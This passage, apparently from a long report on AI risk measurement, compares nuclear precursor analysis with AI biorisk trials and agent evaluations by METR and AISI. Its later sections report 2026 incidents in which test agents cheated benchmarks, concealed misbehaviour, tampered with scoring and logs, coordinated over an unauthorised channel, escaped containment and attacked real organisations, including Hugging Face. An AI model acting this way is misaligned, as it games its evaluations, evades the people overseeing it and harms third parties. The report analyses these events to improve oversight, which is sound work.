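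The programme finds few precursors. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 reports, of which reviewers discarded 141 at the first stage. Nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection of a generator failure for which the plant had filed no report. Inspectors can therefore fill gaps in a reporting scheme by looking for problems themselves. New York City's regulator made little attempt to do this with hiring software.

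The calculation also shows how misleading a plain count can be. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two contributed nearly 70 times as much risk as each of the others. A database that counts every incident equally, as AI incident databases generally do, would not show this difference.

Trends can also differ by severity. Reyes (2004) told the commissioners in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* that from 1993 to 2002, precursors between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 became more common, while those between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 became rarer. The bottom layer of a pyramid can therefore grow while the layer above it shrinks, even when every event in the pyramid concerns the same kind of disaster.

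### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid had eaten through the carbon steel in part of the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless steel lining, about 3/8 of an inch thick, still held in the operating pressure there. The lining was meant to resist corrosion, not to carry that load. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and the emergency systems would have had to take over.

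Those systems had faults of their own. Debris could have plugged the sump that collects escaped water for the pumps to reuse, and the high-pressure pumps had a design deficiency. The NRC's analysts assessed all these problems together. The table shows why that matters, using invented probabilities of core damage within a year.

| | Emergency cooling sound (fails 1 time in 100) | Emergency cooling faulty (fails 1 time in 5) |
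|---|---|---|
| Lid sound (bursts 1 year in 10,000) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Lid corroded (bursts 1 year in 20) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |

Assessing the two faults separately and adding the results would give about 1 in 1,900. The true figure in this example is 1 in 100, about 19 times as high, because each fault makes the other more dangerous. Separate entries for the two faults in an incident database would not show this unless someone had modelled how the faults interact.

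The NRC classed the real case as a significant precursor, which means a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Of the 63,005 events and conditions evaluated for 1969 to 2005, only 26 exceeded 1 in 1,000, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*.

Davis-Besse also shows that the method can be slow. The programme aims to finish an analysis within a year, but the preliminary analysis of Davis-Besse did not go out for peer review until September 2004, two and a half years after the discovery. Researchers first had to study the damaged steel in a laboratory and estimate how likely the lining was to burst. The method is slowest for new kinds of failure, because they need new models, and these are the failures regulators would most like to understand quickly.

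The corrosion also came with less obvious warning than the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, according to *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a review of the event for the US Department of Energy. The review describes the corrosion as more of a "first-of-a-kind" event, particularly for someone who looks only at specific components in specific reactor designs, as the NRC tends to do in the review's view. But inspectors had found cracks in similar parts of the lid at other plants. Whether an event has precursors depends partly on how broadly analysts search for them.

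Core damage is too rare for anyone to check the NRC's probabilities directly, but engineers can check many of the inputs, such as how often a type of generator fails to start. The estimates are therefore much better supported than a forecaster's probability of human extinction, though an error in the model's list of accident sequences could still go unnoticed.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

The nuclear method works as well as it does because engineers know the main routes from a fault to core damage, have records of how often the remaining safeguards fail, and receive compulsory reports of small failures. The technology also changes slowly. In its review of 2015 to 2024, the NRC found no new ways for components to fail and no change in the likelihood of the known accident sequences.

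Compulsory reporting is the easiest of these conditions to meet for AI, and the United States already requires it for certain crashes involving self-driving cars. The new laws on advanced AI models mostly require reports of serious incidents, whereas a nuclear plant may have to report a failed generator that nobody needed at the time. An AI law that requires reports only after serious harm will produce few reports of precursors.

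The causal chain is better understood for some AI risks than for others. The steps of a biological attack are roughly known. Someone has to obtain a pathogen, grow it and release it. Experts still disagree about how AI systems might escape human control, let alone how likely each step would be. For the concentration of power, there may be no single event that marks the disaster.

The reliability of the safeguards is harder to measure. After the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, investigators could describe what the agents had got past. To calculate how close the break-ins came to catastrophe, they would also need to know how often the remaining safeguards fail, and there is no long operating record to show this. The failures may also not be independent. Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 times will both fail once in 10,000 times if their failures are independent, but once in 100 times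 if the same weakness defeats both. This could easily happen when a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another.

AI systems also change within months, so last year's failure rates may be for a product that nobody uses any more. NRC analysts can reuse a risk model of a plant for years, but AI analysts would have to keep rebuilding their risk models.

Multiplying failure rates from ordinary operation would probably underestimate the risk of misuse, because an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard and tries to make it fail. The nuclear programme avoids this problem because it does not evaluate security-related reports.

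For now, AI developers are closer to the refineries than to the nuclear plants. They could count how often an AI agent triggers a safeguard, how many known faults remain unfixed and for how long, and how often staff skip a required test. These counts roughly correspond to Tiers 3 and 4, and they don't require a model of the whole route to catastrophe. Developers would need to adjust them for the amount of use and for changes in monitoring, since a better monitor catches more. A regulator would still learn more about a company's control of its agents from these counts than from a falling rate of offensive chatbot replies. That fall could be real and still be misleading, as the improvement in BP's injury rate was.

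## Biological weapons: from test scores to a laboratory trial

Analysts can list the steps of a biological attack in order, so biology suits something like the nuclear regulator's method better than most AI risks do. But no AI-enabled biological attack had happened when Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* appeared in February 2026, so analysts had no past case to calibrate the method against. Researchers therefore measure individual steps and try to infer how likely the whole sequence is.

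### Six links in a chain

For an AI-assisted attack to become a catastrophe, a person must intend harm, get usable help from a model, obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the agent. Public health services must then fail to contain it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) divides the process from intention to release into seven steps. It judges that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of them easier, but acknowledges that these judgements are subjective.

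| Link | Main evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Past attacks and plots | People who would try only if it became easier |
| Usable help | Knowledge tests, and experts who question chatbots | Whether a novice could use the answers |
| Bench work | Uplift trials | Skilled people and longer projects |
| Materials | Rules on what suppliers may sell, and to whom | How often people get round the rules |
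| Release | Experts who question chatbots | Whether the advice would work |
| Failed containment | Not covered by the tests and trials below | |

The researcher David Manheim told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. AI could increase the number of attempts without changing anyone's motives, because someone who gives up today for lack of skill might try if a chatbot seemed to supply it.

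Some links can also change for reasons unrelated to AI models, and testing a model would not reveal these changes. By November 2026 the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a report in *Science* listed by Homeland Security Newswire. These rules should make materials harder to get. But SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had also scaled back some biodefence funding. The cuts may make containment more likely to fail.

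### What knowledge tests found

The non-profit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55–61% on their own. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

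When models still did worse than experts on such tests, developers could use the scores to help rule out a serious risk. A low score is reasonable evidence of safety, since a model that can't diagnose a failed experiment is unlikely to be able to help someone else do it. High scores are much weaker evidence of danger, because the person using the model still has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and do the work.

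Novices using models scored 28%, compared with 55–61% for models alone. This suggests that much of a model's knowledge doesn't reach the person using it, but the comparison is rough because the models tested alone may have been newer than the ones the novices used.

Companies also pay biosecurity experts to test their models. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask it". SFist reports that the exchange included a hypothetical release of a pathogen. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Relman could tell good advice from bad, which a novice often can't, so his test is better evidence of what information the model can provide than of what most users could do with it.

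### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the bench link directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial, run by the non-profit Active Site, put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and the scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

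Three core tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the completion rate for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
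| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but with only nine successes in total, the difference means very little. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8%, putting it ahead. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

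The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks were much harder than expected, which left the trial too small. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would have detected the effect 73% of the time.

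After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence.) The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. Pooling uses the data more efficiently but assumes the tasks are similar enough for each to be informative about the others.

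The interval includes both no benefit and a doubling, which would be large in the context of weapons. Much larger effects are hard to reconcile with the data, at least for these participants and models. In a separate survey, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, to finish.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead is counted repeatedly. The evidence for cell growth is a little better. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier and, among people who attended nearly every session, significantly more often. But that was one of many comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance.

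### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

There are two main explanations for why models that beat virologists on a test helped novices so little in a laboratory. Novices may lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or watching and that is hard to put into words. Alternatively, the models may have given them bad advice. The difference matters because better models could fix bad advice fairly quickly but might do much less to make up for missing practical skill.

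Some of the trial's findings fit the first explanation. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a technique. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost confidence in its tools, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a SecureBio and RAND reanalysis of the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, found evidence of bad advice. It focused on a planning step in the DNA task that needs only a computer. The original study recorded 56 people as getting this step right, and 12 of them completed the task. The notebooks suggest that only 29 people had a workable plan. About 41% of people with a workable plan (12 of 29) therefore succeeded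 at the bench, compared with the 21% (12 of 56) that the original figures implied.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial seems likely to find more uplift. But the 41% success rate among participants who got the plan right doesn't show that hands-on skill is a minor obstacle. Those participants may have been more capable in general, and 17 of the 29 still failed.

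In another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience for protection is unwise. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for beginners. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same trial. She points out that basic virology is only a fraction of what a weapon requires, and that fewer than 8% of participants completed even the basic virology sequence.

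Some features of the trial made success more likely than in a real attempt, and others made it less likely. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and some tasks were simpler than in real life. But they had only eight weeks, could not study at home and were working for hourly pay and a bonus, whereas someone planning an attack might persist for years. In an article published by METR, one of the trial's co-authors says it isn't yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

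The trial also did not measure how much AI helps experts. A small gain for someone who can already do most of the work could matter more than a large gain for someone who can do none of it. But experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is to design something new.

### How the result changed forecasts

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a paper for the Forecasting Research Institute, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people in three groups to predict the trial's results. All three groups overestimated how much AI would help.

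| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters were the most accurate this time, although they had been less accurate than AI experts on the Mathematical Olympiad. Biosecurity experts came between them and the virologists. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, but the survey included only 17 of them, so the difference could be partly luck.

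Respondents also estimated the chance that humans would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. After learning the trial's result, 65 people answered again, and their median fell to 0.2%. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

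Parry and colleagues then asked people to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in novices' success roughly doubled the estimated risk. One possible explanation is that most of the original 0.3%, 0.2 percentage points, comes from things that don't depend on novices, such as laboratory leaks, and the other 0.1 rises in proportion to novices' success. The total would then be 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7%.

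The forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These figures could well be too low, given how often forecasters have underestimated AI progress and what the notebooks later showed about bad advice.

### Trials are slower than models

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. Companies launched four frontier models during the trial. By November 2026, the newest model used in the trial was more than a year old, and no one had published results from a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

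Knowledge tests are easier to keep up to date. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of how well AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. The test is closer to laboratory work than a written exam is, but it can't measure uplift because it has no human participants.

The METR article proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests. Money would probably not be the main obstacle, because the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading set of biology questions. But the trial took four people more than a year. The proposal also depends on a company being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem, which is impossible for a model that people have already downloaded to their own computers.

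### Decisions without proof

In July 2025, while the trial was under way, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and classified it as "High" in biological capability. Under OpenAI's rules, a "High" model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was applying the stronger safeguards as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. (OpenAI uses similar levels for cyberattacks.)

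The trial tested nearly the same claim on models of the same period, though not on ChatGPT agent itself, and did not confirm it. That doesn't make the precaution a mistake, because nobody had a result in July 2025, and the one that came seven months later was still compatible with a doubling of success. Safeguards also take months to develop, according to the METR article, so a company that waits for a trial to find danger will be unprotected while it builds them. Their main drawback is that models sometimes refuse legitimate questions from scientists, and early use gives developers time to reduce such refusals.

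In 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had reached the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher threshold for help with novel ones. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but still placed it below the higher threshold. Careful experts could easily disagree about where significant help becomes help with something new, because drawing that line is a matter of judgement.

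Developers usually define the thresholds, choose the tests and decide whether their own models have passed. Whether they keep the promises attached to a threshold is a separate problem. The outside experts who test models are often paid consultants, and a company can overrule them. According to SFist, Relman told the *New York Times* that the company whose chatbot he tested had added safeguards afterwards, but that he considered them insufficient.

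Some checks are more independent, though few are free of industry money. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes findings on what models can do in biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supported Active Site's trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design. *Silicon meets DNA*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026 with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies could therefore provide up to two-thirds of the funding for a lab that may have to criticise their models.

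### Multiplying the links

A quantitative risk model tries to combine all the links in one figure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does it like this:

expected casualties per year = N × P × H

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and H is the expected number of casualties if it does. Intent affects N, and public health affects H. As in the nuclear calculation, each p is the chance of passing a stage once the attacker has passed all the earlier ones. If a stage has two independent routes, with a 30% and a 20% chance of success, the attacker needs only one to work, so the chance of passing the stage is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%.

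Olvera uses the same arithmetic to argue that attacks will remain very difficult. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%, and she concludes that the odds would stay extremely low even if AI helped with some steps. That conclusion depends on how much AI helps and how often people try. If AI raised the chance of success on four of the steps to 80%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 5.1%. That is still low for any one attacker, but the same number of attempts would produce more than six times as many successful attacks on average.

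The calculation also allows only one try at each step, so it understates the risk from long chains of steps. With three independent tries, the chance of completing a 50% step rises to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all seven rises to 39%. The true figure would be lower than 39%, because repeated failures often have the same cause, and each try takes time and money and may attract attention.

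*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate a range for how much each factor in that risk would change if a model reached a given score on a test. Random draws from these ranges give a range for the total risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks. Experts have far less evidence to draw on for biology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that uplift studies are common in weapons research because reliable estimates of the risk are lacking.

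Multiplication makes uncertainty grow. Suppose each of four links has an uncertainty factor of 3, in the same 95% sense as in the chatbot estimates. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. If they all point the same way, nothing cancels. For k links, the uncertainty factor for the product is

independent errors: 3^√k

errors that run together: 3^k

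| Number of links | Independent | Together | Range around an estimate of 1 in 10,000 if errors run together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3,300 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 9 | 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 1,100 |
| 4 | 9 | 81 | 1 in 810,000 to 1 in 120 |

With independent errors, the range for four links would be 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 1,100. Real errors probably fall between the two cases, because the same experts often judge several links, and someone who overrates AI at the planning stage will tend to overrate it in the lab too. A simulation that draws each factor separately treats the errors as independent, so its range will be too narrow.

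The uncertainty also raises the expected harm. If the possible values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their average is about 1.9 times the central estimate when the uncertainty factor is 9, and about 12 times when it is 81. Multiplying four best guesses together therefore underestimates the expected harm, perhaps by a lot. Most of the difference comes from the unlikely cases in which every link is weaker than expected, and these are the cases with the least evidence.

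Relative risk is easier to estimate than absolute risk. If AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at the bench and changes nothing else, the risk from novices is 1.4 times what it was, whatever the values of the other links. A developer can use that ratio to help choose safeguards. But a regulator comparing an engineered pandemic with biased hiring software needs the absolute risk, which requires estimating every link, including release and containment. An expert can test whether a chatbot gives advice about a release, but that doesn't show how often a release would succeed or whether public health services would contain the outbreak.

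## Autonomous AI agents: test results and the break-ins of 2026

Researchers know of no AI-enabled biological attack against which to check their risk estimates. AI agents offer a better chance to check such estimates, because in 2026 agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of real organisations during testing. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, but developers and governments had by then been testing agents for years, partly to learn how close they were to large-scale cyberattacks or to escaping human control. Researchers can therefore examine whether the break-ins were foreseeable from the test scores.

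### METR's time horizon

METR, the non-profit that tests AI systems, expresses an agent's ability as a length of time. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent should complete half the time, where a task's length is the time a skilled human needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable timings.
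2. The agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and normally mark them as failures.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the length of the task, p is the chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 1/2. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 0.7 (both invented). The agent would then have an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task, but for a 99% chance the task could last only about ten minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons. It doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks.

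METR's graph doesn't by itself show that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that people often share it to suggest this. An agent with a 16-hour horizon can't do everything that takes a person 16 hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also times people who are new to each task, and someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

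Measured time horizons have nonetheless grown very fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The old tasks gave 109 days for the same period, so the choice of tasks accounts for some of the apparent speed.

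By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the test was nearly saturated, meaning that models were completing most of it, so it was hard to tell good models from better ones. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

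METR published a new version on 20 November, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. In the update's title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the models' abilities as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

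### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking more directly. Its simpler tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the agent exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73%. But AISI points out that each puzzle tests one skill, while a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many machines.

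AISI built The Last Ones, a simulation of a corporate network. An AI agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over entirely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to a summary of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

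Small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase the number of complete attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to finish 30% of the time, and about 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. The average number of steps completed may therefore give an earlier warning than the number of complete attacks. Tokenfeed, a weaker source than AISI, reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six times out of ten. That version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had managed before, and AISI announced it would build harder tests.

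Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculates that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. That matters to a company hiring someone to test its defences, but it is less reassuring about attackers, who need only one success. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one complete attack, although the failures might alert the defenders.

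AISI also told the model to attack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability* quotes the institute as saying that the model was "explicitly directed and given network access to do so". The result was evidence of capability, but it did not show whether an agent would attack anyone without being asked.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and was running many copies of each in separate, closed environments. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the main model involved was an unreleased internal research model, comparable in scale to its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

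OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to spend six days on its premises. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been using an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that worked across the whole benchmark, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). They then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The news agency AFP reported that nearly 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

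The agents do not seem to have wanted to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they were searching the company's datasets for answers to the test, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked. On either account, they attacked an outside company to get a better test score.

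The contents list of OpenAI's technical report includes two earlier incidents, unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage in early July after agents compromised a shared internal system. Both were precursors in the nuclear regulator's sense. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

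Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August.

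### Other break-ins during tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency. In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident, Reuters reported.

AISI had trouble containing agents too. In one of its own evaluations, it found 19 cases in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unapproved actions, including "unprompted" attacks on real people and organisations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute knew of no real-world harm. The same problem affected two rival companies and a government tester, so it is hard to blame on one careless team.

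### What the scores had left out

| Question | Evidence before July | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Could agents carry out a long attack? | Yes, in AISI's simulation | They did so against real companies |
| Would they attack without being asked? | METR had seen cheating and concealment, but AISI had ordered its attacks | They did, to score better on a test |
| Would the test environment contain them? | Neither test measured this | It failed at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI |
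| Would the developer notice in time? | METR thought OpenAI's monitoring was a good sign | OpenAI failed to act on signs from May onwards |
| Would the public find out quickly? | Neither test measured this | It took days for Hugging Face, and months for Anthropic's earliest case |

METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. METR (2026) focused on capability because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. But it also reported that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour.

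METR described this as reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect and report open cheating, it would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. The argument was sensible about detection, but it assumed that OpenAI would respond to what it detected. METR also credited OpenAI with extensive monitoring of the models it used internally. Three weeks later, the victim made the first public report of the attack.

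In hindsight, the cheating was probably the best warning in the evaluation, because exploiting a flaw in a test to get a higher score is a small-scale version of what the agents did in July. METR treated the cheating mainly as an obstacle to measuring the time horizon.

Neither measure covers cooperation between agents. METR's runs are independent, and AISI also counts separate attempts. Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, but a tester who watched only ten of them would probably see none succeed. If the agents share a message board, one agent's discovery becomes available to all the others.

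The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argue that the hacking incidents were failures of security, not of the models, and that phrases like "rogue model" shift blame from a company to its product (Gebru and Bender 2026, *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, roughly "Don't be fooled by AI companies' hype", in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition). They are right that OpenAI chose to reduce the safeguards and build the test environment, and it is responsible for both. But poor security explains only how the agents could get out, not why they looked for a way out. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI itself concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. That conclusion doesn't excuse the company, because it is also responsible for the tendencies of the models it trains.

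### Pauses, restrictions and a shelved model

OpenAI responded partly by limiting access to hacking capabilities. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the level above "High". It then released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause that covered most training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that got round a restriction on internet access on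 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The obstacle in this case was the model's behaviour; OpenAI had been prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions, even after rating its cyber capability at the highest level. The delay was fairly short, as GPT-6.2 Astra was available by early December, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

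OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, and that much of the growth came after the company responded to the July attack. The attack appears to have moved people to safety work faster than the earlier test scores had, though more time doesn't guarantee better results.

Outside investigators still depend on the companies for access. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Redwood's web version of the report gives 26 June as the start, but either start date excludes the signs in May. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder lists what investigators would need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models and search their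 training data. With that access, they could find out how often similar behaviour had occurred during training, which might show whether the July events were a rare accident or the result of a common tendency that the models finally had a chance to act on.

### How to score a model that cheats

METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
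|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

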